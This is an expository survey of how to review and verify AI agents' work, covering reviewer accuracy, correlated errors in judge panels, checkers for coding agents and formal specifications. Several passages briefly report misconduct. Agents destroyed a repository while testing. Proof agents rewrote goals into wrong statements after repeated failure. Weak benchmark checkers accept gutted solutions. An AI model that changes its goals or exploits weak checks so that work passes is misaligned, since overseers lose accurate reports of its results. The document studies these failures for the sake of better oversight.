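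Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tracked the result of every rejection. The specialist, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems once each. A reviewer read each problem and solution, without the answer key, and either accepted the solution or rejected it with a critique. The specialist then revised each rejected solution once. All the reviewers saw the same 100 initial solutions, so luck in the first attempt can't explain the differences between reviewers.

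The reviewers were Flash-Lite itself, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as a mid-tier model from another family, and Llama 3.1 8B, which could solve almost none of the problems.

| | No review | Self-review | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 52% | 58% | 64% | 52% |
| Wrong answers rejected (recall) | – | 41 of 48 (85%) | 27 of 48 (56%) | 2 of 48 (4%) |
| Right answers rejected | – | 18 of 52 (35%) | 1 of 52 (2%) | 0 of 52 |
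| Repairs | – | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Damage | – | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Tokens per problem | 668 | 2,207 | 3,511 | 1,353 |

The accuracy formula reproduces the results. Self-review repaired 9 of 48 wrong answers (R = 0.1875) and damaged 3 of 52 right ones (D = 0.0577). For gpt-oss-20b, R is 0.25 (12 of 48) and D is zero.

Self-review: 0.52 + 0.48 × 0.1875 − 0.52 × 0.0577 = 0.52 + 0.09 − 0.03 = 0.58

gpt-oss-20b: 0.52 + 0.48 × 0.25 − 0.52 × 0 = 0.52 + 0.12 = 0.64

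The 12-point gain is statistically significant (p = 0.0005), but the 6-point gain (p = 0.146) and the 6-point difference between the two reviewers (p = 0.238) are not. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that gpt-oss-20b led to better final answers than self-review. The difference in false rejections is much clearer. Self-review rejected 17 right answers that gpt-oss-20b accepted, while gpt-oss-20b rejected no right answers that self-review accepted.

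Self-review caught more errors than gpt-oss-20b did, but led to fewer corrections. It flagged 85% of wrong answers (recall), the specialist changed 78% of those (uptake), and 28% of the changed answers were right (success). With gpt-oss-20b as reviewer, the rates were 56%, 89% and 50%. R is the product of the three rates. Self-review did little damage only because the specialist ignored 15 of its 18 false rejections. Each problem has one right answer, so changing all 18 correct answers would have made them wrong and lowered accuracy to 43%.

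Using Llama 3.1 8B as the reviewer changed no final answers and doubled the number of tokens used. In one case, its review praised a solution that gave 6 when the reference answer was 133, and fluently restated the solution's reasoning.

Which reviewer is better depends on what the system does with rejected answers. The self-reviewer accepted 41 answers, of which 34 (83%) were right, while gpt-oss-20b accepted 72, of which 51 (71%) were right. If the system discards rejected answers or sends them to a person, self-review has the advantage of being stricter, but it also rejected a third of the right answers. It would also score higher on Lu and colleagues' measure, with a verifier gain of 31 points against 19. If the system revises rejected answers, self-review's false rejections become a risk, and gpt-oss-20b is the better reviewer.

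The study, which Tanveer calls a controlled pilot, was limited to one specialist, one round of revision and one set of review instructions. It used only problems with numeric answers, which favours number theory and combinatorics and leaves out proofs. To stay within a provider's rate limit, the harness showed reviewers only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so they could miss an early mistake or wrongly suspect a gap. Even so, 16 of gpt-oss-20b's reviews broke off before reaching a verdict, and the harness counted them as approvals. The model's measured recall is therefore a lower bound, but the completed reviews might also have included false rejections.

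The paper's title attributes the result to capability, but each change of reviewer also changed the model family. A model as capable as gpt-oss-20b might have done as well if it came from the specialist's family, or worse if it came from a third family. gpt-oss-20b was also never tested on solving the problems alone. If it can solve many that Flash-Lite can't, its critiques may have helped by passing on better answers, and the builder could use it as the specialist instead. The claim that capability doesn't govern repair skill is also unproven. Repairs made up 50% of the specialist's answer changes after gpt-oss-20b's critiques and 26% after its own critiques. That gap is large, but 59 changes are too few to confirm it (p = 0.096).

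The study also lacks a matched-budget comparison. With as many tokens as it used with gpt-oss-20b, Flash-Lite could have attempted each problem five times and taken the most common answer. Huang and colleagues compared this kind of majority vote with a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read and revised each other's GSM8K answers. With nine answers per problem in both cases, debate reached 83.0% accuracy and majority vote reached 88.2%.

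### Voting rules

Several reviewers can do better than one if they make different mistakes. Take an invented panel of three, each of which approves 90% of correct work and 30% of wrong work. If their errors are independent and all three must approve, a correct candidate passes with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

and a wrong one with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. A majority rule also accepts candidates that exactly two reviewers approve. It passes 0.729 + 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 97.2% of correct work and 0.027 + 3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 21.6% of wrong work.

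At the other extreme, the reviewers share every error and always give the same verdict. The panel then passes 90% and 30% under either rule, the same as a single reviewer, but needs three times as many reviews. In the table's intermediate case, the reviewers share a single verdict on 40% of candidates and judge the rest independently, which gives any two of them an error correlation of 0.4.

| Rule | Work | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.4 | Fully shared errors |
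|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three must approve | Correct | 72.9% pass | 79.7% pass | 90% pass |
| | Wrong | 2.7% pass | 13.6% pass | 30% pass |
| Two of three must approve | Correct | 97.2% pass | 94.3% pass | 90% pass |
| | Wrong | 21.6% pass | 25.0% pass | 30% pass |

Shared errors among reviewers weaken a unanimity rule the most. A builder who assumes reviewers err independently expects about one wrong candidate in 37 to pass, but when their errors have a correlation of 0.4, about one in seven passes.

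The best rule also depends on what happens after a rejection. Suppose 80% of candidates are correct before review and the reviewers' errors are independent. If the system requires unanimous approval and discards rejected work, about 99% of the accepted candidates are correct, but 27% of the correct candidates are lost.

If the specialist revises rejected work instead, it may make those correct candidates wrong. In the earlier invented system, the specialist changes 80% of the candidates it gets back. Of those it changes, half of the wrong ones become right and three quarters of the right ones become wrong. At these rates, final accuracy is 80.8% with one reviewer, 84.9% with a majority of three and 74.8% with unanimity. Requiring unanimity catches the most errors but leaves the system less accurate than it would be with no review.

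### How much reviewers' errors overlap

A common way to express the overlap is the number of independent judges a panel is worth. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average of nine independent readings is much less noisy than one reading, but if all nine err in the same direction on the same items, averaging doesn't reduce that shared error. As the number of readings n grows, the effective number of independent readings approaches but can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors.

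*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied this to a labelling task with known answers. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 items (5.1%), where even a unanimous vote gave no warning of the error. Fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges were independent.

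Giving judges different instructions does little to make their errors independent. *SynthAVE* (2026), a method for labelling product data, used 21 judge configurations. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so together they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a judge with a new prompt helped much less than adding one from a new family. The full panel still beat every individual judge.

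Using judges from different model families doesn't eliminate shared errors either. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and shared errors persisted across model families, prompt styles and training seeds. Two Qwen judges that differed only in training seed had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

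Better models may be more likely to share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Wrong answers picked at random on four-option questions would match a third of the time. Models with the same architecture or provider made more similar errors, but large and accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their architectures and providers differed.

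### Eight reviewers worth fewer than three people

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compared panels of models with panels of human peer reviewers, using 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences from 2021 to 2025. The model panels had up to eight members, which Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) lists as coming from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Kimi families. The comparison covered independent reviews, the authors' rebuttal, discussion among reviewers and the decision of the area chair, who weighs the reviews.

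Individually, the models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as closely as humans agreed with each other, with Kimi K3 the closest. But all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as humans', and their pooled reviews missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

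The models' shared errors persisted through the rebuttal, the discussion and the final decision. According to Newsroom America, the models' scores became more alike after they read each other's reviews, but the scores didn't get closer to the human assessments. Bertalanič and Fortuna report a similar problem in *The Cost of Consensus*, which studied unguided debates among copies of one model. On hard benchmarks, the debates often did worse than a single model correcting its own work alone, because the agents deferred to each other and settled on wrong answers. A harness should therefore collect each reviewer's verdict before showing it anyone else's.

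Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including more diverse models, prompts that pointed out missed weaknesses and instructions that discouraged conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores. Both criteria matter because making some reviewers worse is an easy way to increase disagreement among them.

The effect on decisions is less certain. When nine models acted as area chairs and read AI-written reviews, all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers, compared with 5.8% when they read the human reviews, Newsroom America reports. But the conference had used those human reviews to make its decisions, so models reading them had an advantage in predicting the outcome.

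### From papers to checkable answers

Wei and colleagues count a model's departure from human judgments as an error, although a conference paper has no answer key. If all eight models judged a paper correctly and the human reviewers didn't, the study would record eight shared errors. Its main measure of missed weaknesses also doesn't count valid problems that only the models raised.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged 2,960 individual points from AI and human reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. The AI reviewers had a higher share of points that were correct, significant and well supported than the top-rated human reviewers, and they raised valid criticisms that the humans had missed. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, also judge AI reviews better than those of well-paid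 experts on every measure they tried. But in the first study, the AI reviewers' points overlapped much more than the humans' points did, so a panel can gain little from its size even when every reviewer is excellent.

Testing reviewers on planted errors comes closer to having an answer key. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, inserted 100 errors into ten psychology papers and ran the papers through frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors, the worst 30, and all of them together 93. The seven that no system found were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper.

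Pooling clearly helped here, despite the overlap. This is consistent with a low effective number of judges, because Litvak counted an error as found if any system reported it, while the earlier studies measured how often judges fail together. But accepting every objection amounts to requiring unanimous approval, since one complaint is enough to send a paper back. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so the 93 could have come with many invalid objections.

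Reviewer models can raise many false alarms. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four current models review 200 articles that leading journals had published that year. Of the 800 reviews, 75.6% called for major revision or rejection, with rates for individual models ranging from 17.5% to 100%. When the articles contained one planted flaw, the models found it between 17.0% and 60.5% of the time. Published articles can have real faults, so the 75.6% may include some justified verdicts. But a reviewer that rejects every article doesn't help identify the bad ones, and under a unanimity rule it would block everything.

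*Nine Judges* also found shared errors on tasks with known answers. The figure of 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers doesn't carry over to such tasks, because it depends on how much the humans agreed about machine learning papers. Much of a paper's score also reflects taste in what is novel or important, whereas a reviewer can check an arithmetic answer by working the problem again. Lu and colleagues found that review helped more on mathematics and logic than on factual questions, where a reviewer needs much the same knowledge as the specialist. In the debt job, three models may all wrongly count leases as borrowings if they rely on what they remember about accounting.

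### Selecting a panel

A builder can measure the overlap between reviewers by running each possible reviewer on a few hundred past candidates whose correctness is known. Recall and the false-rejection rate are enough to choose the first reviewer. The useful measure for choosing the second is how many of the first reviewer's misses it catches.

In a hypothetical test with 100 wrong candidates, reviewer A catches 70. Reviewer B catches 65, but A already caught 60 of those, so B adds 5. Reviewer C catches only 45 but adds 20. If B and C falsely reject about the same share of correct work, C is the better partner for A, even though it is weaker alone. The test should also include correct candidates, because two reviewers with different false alarms will send back more good work when either can reject it.

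The builder can then calculate the result of each voting rule from the recorded verdicts, without assuming that the reviewers make errors independently. The test should also include a single reviewer and several attempts by the specialist at the same cost. If a third reviewer rarely changes the outcome, its budget is probably better spent giving the other two something to check against.

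## Giving the reviewer evidence to check against

A reviewer can catch an error only if the information it sees gives some sign of the error. If it reads only that Northfield's total borrowings were $960 million, it can't tell whether the figure came from the right year, however capable its model is. Builders decide which errors the reviewer can find when they choose what goes into its context window and which tools it can use.

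### What each kind of evidence reveals

| The reviewer gets | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| The output alone | Contradictions, bad arithmetic, claims that conflict with general knowledge | A plausible figure from the wrong source |
| The requirements | Missing parts, wrong formats, broken limits | Work that only appears to meet a requirement |
| The list of changes | Unintended edits, required edits that are absent | Effects on files outside the list |
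| The full record of the work | Skipped checks, guesses presented as findings | Mistakes the specialist never noticed and explained confidently |
| Tools to run or inspect the output | Failures that appear only in use, results that were never saved | Failures in cases the reviewer doesn't try |
| The verdict of an external checker | Violations of the rules in the checker | Anything the rules leave out |

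The full record of a specialist's work can show that it never properly tested a good-looking result. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. Both produced a faster query. In one, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two sets of results. In the other, it built a new database and never compared the results on the real one. *AgentLens* (2026) lists misleading validation and partly met requirements among the faults that a full record shows but automatic tests usually miss.

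A reviewer that reads the record still misses many errors. Kwok and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash pairs of records from Terminal-Bench, one from a successful attempt and one from a failed attempt at the same task. The model scored the successful attempt higher in 73.1% of pairs with the simplest scoring method and in 78.3% with combined scores on three criteria, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

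Letting the reviewer inspect the results of the agent's work can help more. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested reviewers of agents that operate phones and desktop computers, with every reviewer running on Gemini 3 Flash. A reviewer that judged the recorded run wrongly accepted 15.4% of failed attempts on the AndroidWorld benchmark and 27.9% on OSWorld. VeriCUA doesn't trust the agent's message that the task is complete, and it could also open the files, databases and screens as the agent had left them. It wrongly accepted 7.7% and 13.9%.

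VeriCUA reached no verdict on about a fifth of attempts. The researchers counted these as rejections, which lowers the rate of wrong acceptances. On OSWorld, it also accepted a slightly smaller share of successful attempts (71.3% against 75.0%). But on AndroidWorld it accepted a much larger share (87.9% against 69.7%), so extra strictness can't explain its advantage there.

### Seventeen ways to check a coding agent

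The broadest comparison of checking methods comes from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*. They tested 17 designs with seven coding models on selected tasks from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. The designs fall into four layers, according to when the check happens and who does it:

- Initial instructions tell the agent at the start to run its work, inspect the result and fix any faults.
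- Reminders repeat this request while the agent works, either after each edit or every few turns.
- Completion gates stop the agent when it tries to finish and send it back to work.
- Independent review gives the work to a second model, which starts with an empty context window, runs its own checks and returns its findings for the agent to act on.

In Terminal-Bench runs without added checking, agents followed only 6–14% of their editing turns with a recognised check before the next edit, so reminders could have prompted many more checks.

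For each layer, the table gives the range of the designs' average gains, in percentage points, and the cost relative to the same agent without the design. The last column gives the total number of combinations of design, model and benchmark, and how many scored below the baseline.

| Layer | Terminal-Bench gain | Cost | SWE-bench gain | Cost | Scores that fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions (2 designs) | +1.2 to +3.3 | 1.03–1.08× | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–0.94× | 9 of 28 |
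| Reminders (3) | +3.5 to +5.4 | 0.90–1.12× | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–0.89× | 11 of 42 |
| Completion gates (8) | +0.7 to +6.0 | 1.60–1.76× for rejections | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.56× for rejections | 27 of 112 |
| Independent review (4) | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13–1.25× | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.04× | 5 of 56 |

Independent review had the largest average gains and the fewest losses. The best completion gate nearly matched it on SWE-bench Verified but cost about 50% more than the baseline.

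The reviewer in that gate rejected every candidate, right or wrong, without giving reasons. When the agent tried to finish or had used 80% of its time, the harness sent it a message saying that an automated check had found the task incomplete, although it had run no check. The gate still raised average accuracy by about 6 points on both benchmarks. Rejecting everything did less harm than it would on a multiple-choice test, because an agent can recheck a working program without breaking it.

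The changes differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. This table shows one design from each layer, with the change on Terminal-Bench first and the change on SWE-bench Verified second.

| Coding model | Instruction in system prompt | Reminder after edits | Early rejection | Review of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | +7.1 / +1.1 | +14.3 / −4.6 | +8.3 / +2.3 | +19.0 / 0.0 |
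| Qwen3.8-Max | +8.0 / −2.3 | +13.3 / 0.0 | +8.0 / +1.1 | +10.7 / +4.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | +6.0 / +6.9 | +4.8 / +1.1 | 0.0 / +11.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.0 / +2.3 | +3.6 / −2.3 | +17.9 / +4.6 | +9.5 / +6.9 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | +4.8 / +4.6 | +4.8 / −1.1 | +1.2 / +9.2 | +3.6 / +3.4 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | −2.4 / +2.3 | +1.2 / −1.1 | 0.0 / +3.4 | −1.2 / +17.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.0 / +12.6 | −3.6 / +5.7 | +7.1 / +11.5 | +7.1 / +13.8 |

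The largest loss came from a gate that prompted agents to run and check their work. The gate lowered DeepSeek V4-Flash's Terminal-Bench score by 10.7 points but raised Qwen3.8-Max's by 12.0. Some of the variation is probably chance, since the result of a single run changes a model's score by more than a point.

Checking can also damage the work. In one task, the agent had to set up a code repository that published its contents to a website. When instructed to test its work, Qwen3.7-Max deleted the repository to prepare for another test and lost the publishing script. In a run with a completion gate, Kimi-K2.7-Code left its test content on the published branches. Both runs failed, while the matching runs without these instructions passed.

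### What the comparison can and can't separate

The reviewer was always Qwen3.7-Plus. Unlike a completion gate, it was a different model with a fresh context, and it returned specific findings. The experiment didn't test a fresh copy of the coding model as reviewer, or a reviewer that could read but not run anything, so a builder can't attribute the gains to the tools alone or to the change of model alone.

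Zhang, Zhu and colleagues chose 31 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks after a pilot with four of the coding models, so that the set included tasks the models usually solved, sometimes solved and usually failed. For SWE-bench Verified, they started with 30 of the 500 tasks and adjusted the set after seeing baseline results. Selecting tasks this way makes improvements and losses easier to see, but gains on the full benchmarks could differ.

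The low cost of review depends partly on prices. Qwen3.7-Plus costs less than a quarter as much per output token as the two Qwen Max models, but four times as much as DeepSeek V4-Flash. With very cheap specialists, review would probably add a larger share to the bill. The extra spending alone doesn't explain the gains, since the rejection gates cost much more and produced smaller gains on Terminal-Bench. A second full attempt at each task would have roughly doubled the cost.

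### The COBOL program

In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent must rewrite an old COBOL program in Python so that it produces exactly the same data files. The program records book sales between users and updates their account balances. Qwen3.7-Max wrote a Python version, tried it on valid and invalid transactions, found that the files matched and declared the task complete.

The reviewer then ran both programs on a transaction whose amount field was too short. Both read the field as an amount far larger than the buyer's balance, so the balance fell below zero. The Python program wrote the new balance with a minus sign, but the COBOL program stored balances in a field that holds only digits, so it wrote the same number without the sign. The minus sign made the Python file 103 bytes long, one more than the COBOL file, and broke the fixed layout of the record.

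To find the fault, the reviewer only had to try an unusual input and compare two files. Someone reading the Python code would have seen an ordinary subtraction, and would have had to notice that the COBOL field was unsigned, think of a case in which the balance went negative, and work out what each language would write. The reviewer's feedback included the result of its test, so Qwen3.7-Max could reproduce the fault, correct the number format and confirm that the files now matched. The revised program passed the grader. In a run without the reviewer, the same model again found no differences in its own tests, but the grader rejected its accounts file.

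An agent's own tests tend to repeat its assumptions. In another task, MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a search pattern for dates on lines that also contained an internet address. It assumed the address came first, and the pattern passed all 39 of the model's own final tests but failed the grader. In a separate run, the reviewer tried a line with the date first, and the pattern found nothing. MiniMax-M2.5 then fixed the pattern and passed.

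The COBOL reviewer also had the original program, a rare advantage because it could supply the right answer for any input. In the debt job, the nearest equivalent is the annual report. The reviewer needs to open its balance sheet to check the figure, because from the specialist's summary alone it can only judge whether the summary sounds right.

### What the reviewer should read

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues varied what the reviewer read and what they instructed it to do. They gave it the task and either the agent's changes alone or the changes with the full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. They told it either to build a checklist from the requirements, or to build the checklist and also look for the agent's claims and assumptions and try to disprove each one. The table shows the average gain in percentage points.

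| Checklist based on | Terminal-Bench, changes | Terminal-Bench, full record | SWE-bench, changes | SWE-bench, full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | +6.9 | +9.5 | +6.6 | +3.9 |
| Requirements and the agent's claims | +5.9 | +8.4 | +5.1 | +6.1 |

The full record raised Terminal-Bench scores by about 2.5 points with either checklist. On SWE-bench Verified, it raised scores by 1 point with one checklist and lowered them by 2.7 points with the other. Kimi-K2.7-Code strongly affects the SWE-bench averages. Without it, the gain from the full record and a requirements checklist would be about 1.9 points instead of 3.9.

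The two checklists are hard to rank from the table because their gains are measured from different baselines. The +5.9 is measured from a baseline of 56.8%, while the other Terminal-Bench designs start from 55.1%. When both reviewers saw only the changes, the one that used the agent's claims had slightly higher final accuracy, at 62.7% against 62.0%.

A third test used 18 visual and interactive tasks, such as building a playable game or a 3D lamp. Raters compared results produced with and without each review design, without knowing which was which. They preferred the reviewed version by a margin of 21.2 percentage points when the reviewer saw the changes and 13.2 points when it saw the full record. Requiring the reviewer to look at the rendered result raised these margins to 23.8 and 21.6 points. Most of the advantage came from Qwen3.8-Max, whose margins ranged from 71 to 92 points. For the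 other six models, the simple averages were about 11 and 4 points, or 13 and 10 when the reviewer had to look at the rendered result.

The researchers recommend giving the reviewer the requirements and the changes by default. This is reasonable mainly because the full record raised the reviewer's cost by 29–43% on the coding benchmarks without consistently improving results. A long record may also lead the reviewer to adopt the specialist's interpretation of the task. A harness can partly avoid these problems by storing the record where the reviewer can search it after making its own checklist.

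### More rounds or more reviewers

The team also varied how much review each task received, again on Terminal-Bench, by adding rounds or reviewers. In each extra round, the reviewer checks the revised work. Extra reviewers check the same work separately, and the agent receives their combined findings.

| Review | Average accuracy | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | – |
| One reviewer, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
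| One reviewer, two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| Two reviewers, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| One reviewer, four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |
| Four reviewers, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |

The first round of review added 5.9 points, the second added 2.9, and the third and fourth together added 0.5. Four reviewers did about as well as four rounds and cost 19% less. The reviewers' work cost about $0.14 per run in both cases, so the saving came from the coding agent, which revised its work once instead of after every round.

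The second round helped some models and hurt others, raising Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowering Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7% to 58.3%. All the reviewers were Qwen3.7-Plus, so the experiment doesn't show what a mixed panel would add. The differences between the larger settings are also too small to show which is best.

### Taking the inspection away

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the value of inspection more directly in *Verify by Doing*. In their system, one agent attempts a task several times and an evaluator compares the attempts. The evaluator's findings also change both agents' instructions for the next round. Neither agent receives the benchmark's scores or reference answers.

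The evaluator can open files and query the applications used for the work. For a budget spreadsheet, for example, it first checked only the labels and column headings. It later read the cells, so it could test whether the expenses added up and each one had the right payer.

In the version without active inspection, the evaluator judged the attempts only from their existing records. The main experiments used DeepSeek V4-Flash, with three runs of each version.

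| Benchmark | With inspection | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench, 600 office workflows | 37.0% | 34.3% | 2.7 points |
| Banking, 97 customer service tasks | 49.5% | 46.0% | 3.5 points |
| GDPval, 133 professional documents | 82.4% | 80.5% | 1.9 points |

The first two rows show the share of tasks passed, and the third shows an average quality score. The differences are roughly one to two times the standard deviations between runs (1.4 to 2.2 points), so any one of them could be partly due to chance. But scores were lower without inspection on all three benchmarks, in all six domains of AutomationBench and in all nine sectors of GDPval, so the effect is probably real.

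The 2.7 points come partly from better verdicts and partly from the evaluator's findings, from which the working agent learned how to do the task. In one case, the working agents reported that they couldn't find a contact list, and the evaluator found it through an operation they had missed. The next attempt used that operation and succeeded.

Inspection also fails when the evaluator misunderstands what it finds. In a finance task, the evaluator mistook a file's save time for the date of a business event and chose an attempt that failed.

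### A small scientific test of feedback

A system can use an evaluator to judge its work without sending the results back to the agent. *AbsorbEvo* (Feng, Zhao and Yao, 2026) compared withholding the results with sending them back, in a system that designs structures that absorb microwaves. A physics simulator calculates how each design performs, and a program checks that the simulation is sound.

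With or without the evaluator's feedback during the work, the system met its targets on all seven tasks that needed a full simulation and succeeded every time on five other tasks. Because it never failed without feedback, these tests can't show whether feedback would help on harder tasks. The instructions in both versions also contained lessons from earlier evaluated designs.

A separate test, which used GPT-6 Luna on 24 tasks with five proposals for each, had more room for improvement. The system succeeded on 19 tasks when it could use each new simulation result to choose its next design, and on 15 when it couldn't. Feedback repaired four of the nine failures and damaged none of the 15 successes. Four changes are too few to rule out chance (p = 0.125), but the system also produced 53 designs that met their targets with feedback, compared with 28 without it.

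The feedback here was a measured result from a simulator, so this isn't evidence that a written critique would work as well. Feng and colleagues also tested the program that checks the simulations. It found all 20 faults they planted and raised no false alarms on 17 sound cases. But a physically valid simulation can describe a poor absorber, and some versions of the system produced more valid results than successful designs.

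### Writing a checker for each task

Most tasks don't come with a simulator or a test suite, so a builder may ask an agent to write one. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies how to do this well. An agent running on GLM-5.2 reads a task and writes a program that will later accept or reject attempts at it. The agent doesn't see a reference answer or any of the attempts.

Veritas gives the agent a list of the evidence that the program will have when it runs. It also provides a library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance, law and airline service, which cover obligations that a task may not mention. Finally, it supplies nine principles for writing fair checks. One of them is that a correct answer must pass even if it differs in form from the expected one.

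The researchers removed one aid at a time and measured how closely the resulting programs agreed with the benchmarks' official verdicts. They used Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement, and counted a missing verdict as wrong.

| Version | τ²-bench, customer service | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| All three aids | 0.787 | 0.741 |
| Without the list of evidence | 0.726 | 0.579 |
| Without the rule library | 0.472 | 0.741 |
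| Without the principles | 0.250 | 0.709 |
| No aids | 0.563 | 0.678 |

On customer service tasks, an agent with the evidence list and the rules but no principles did worse than one with no aids. It wrote more checks, and many of them rejected correct work. On SWE-bench Verified, removing the evidence list mainly caused programs to fail without giving a verdict. Veritas did not use the rule library there, because it uses the library only when the program has access to the record of the agent's work.

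Each version ran only once, and repeated runs of another configuration on τ²-bench differed by as much as 0.083. The drop from 0.787 to 0.726 could be due to chance, but the other two drops on that benchmark are much larger. The rule library included the titles of τ²-bench's banking policies and statements from its other airline tasks, so a more general library might help less.

One of Veritas's rules, useful for any reviewer, is that the agent's account can't override the final state of the system when that state can settle a question. The researchers took a successful run of a banking task and removed the step that recorded the customer's identity check. The conversation still contained the customer's date of birth, and a program written without the aids accepted this as proof of the check. Veritas's program looked for the record in the database and rejected the run.

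Generated checkers are often too strict. On Terminal-Bench, the checkers from Veritas rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. If a harness sent every rejected candidate back for revision, specialists would have to change a lot of correct work.

### When the standard is wrong

Official tests more often make the opposite mistake of accepting wrong solutions. Zhang, Bai and colleagues audited the checkers of six benchmarks by running them on deliberately altered solutions. In DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the checkers for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the reference solution after the researchers had removed one section of it. A checker for a medical survival analysis accepted a solution whose survival times were random numbers, because the checker only searched the script for certain expressions.

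*SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes between weak tests that never run the code affected by a change and those that run it but accept behaviour that is only superficially right. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, in which a change to Django, a web framework, altered how one function rewrites special characters. The tests check that function's output but not a second function that depends on it to turn web addresses into links. A patch can therefore pass every test and still break the links.

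A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, which no set of tests can do. But it shows only that the program meets its specification, the precise statement of what the program must do. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, and a proof checker would correctly accept the proof. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

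*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested this on all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, using Claude Opus 4.8. About a quarter of the patches that passed every hidden test still gave a wrong result on some input. Giving the model a correct formal specification raised the share of issues resolved from 85.0% to 95.1%. When the model had to write its own specification and prove its code against it, it did no better than without one. Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit, usually because they covered only part of the required behaviour.

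The 10-point gain is an estimate of how much a correct specification helps, but a builder may not be able to obtain such a specification. The researchers' pipeline wrote the specifications with access to the known fix and the hidden tests. The proof also applies to a version of the code translated into a verification language, and it relies on assumptions about the existing functions that the code calls. If the translation or an assumption is wrong, the Python program can still fail.

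No proof can establish that a specification matches what its author wanted. In the Fermat project, a separate program could compare the final theorem with an accepted statement, but most jobs have no such statement. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project that formalised statistical learning theory in Lean, reports that its most dangerous failure was a valid proof of a wrongly stated goal. Three wrong statements survived several rounds of review by the AI before a person found counterexamples. In each case, the agent had repeatedly failed to finish the proof and tried increasingly drastic rewrites. Repeated failure is therefore a reason to check the statement as well as the proof.

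This also affects how a supervisor should measure progress. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) counts a faithful statement without a proof as progress, but requires agents to undo a proved statement that doesn't match the original. If a harness counts only finished proofs or passing tests, it rewards specialists for making the statement easier.

### Preparing the evidence

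A builder can test a checker before relying on it. The checker should reject the starting state, before any work is done, and any known faulty version. It should also reject a correct solution with one necessary step removed, and accept correct solutions that look different from the expected one. Ma and colleagues apply similar tests to their specifications, and require each to reject the code as it was before the fix.

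The reviewer should work on a copy if its tests can change files or send messages. It also needs a way to report that it couldn't check a requirement, so that the harness can fetch the missing document or ask a person. If the reviewer can only accept or reject, missing evidence leads to false acceptances or false rejections.

For the debt job, the reviewer's packet could contain the assignment, the specialist's figures and the relevant pages of the annual report. A script can add up the debt components, and the reviewer can check the labels, dates and units against the pages. Neither check would show that the person who asked for the comparison wanted leases included, so the supervisor should settle that with them before the specialists start.

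## Getting from a critique to a correct revision, and when to stop

A reviewer can find a real error and the final answer can still be wrong. If a system logs only the reviewer's verdicts, the logs don't show whether the reviewer missed the error, the reviser ignored the critique, or the revision failed to fix the problem.

Even a single model can find an error in its own work and fail to fix it. According to *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, a model trained to notice its own errors often repeats the original mistake after noticing it. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, five models revised wrong answers about 3 to 21 times as often as right ones on one test, so they had some ability to spot errors, but their accuracy hardly changed.

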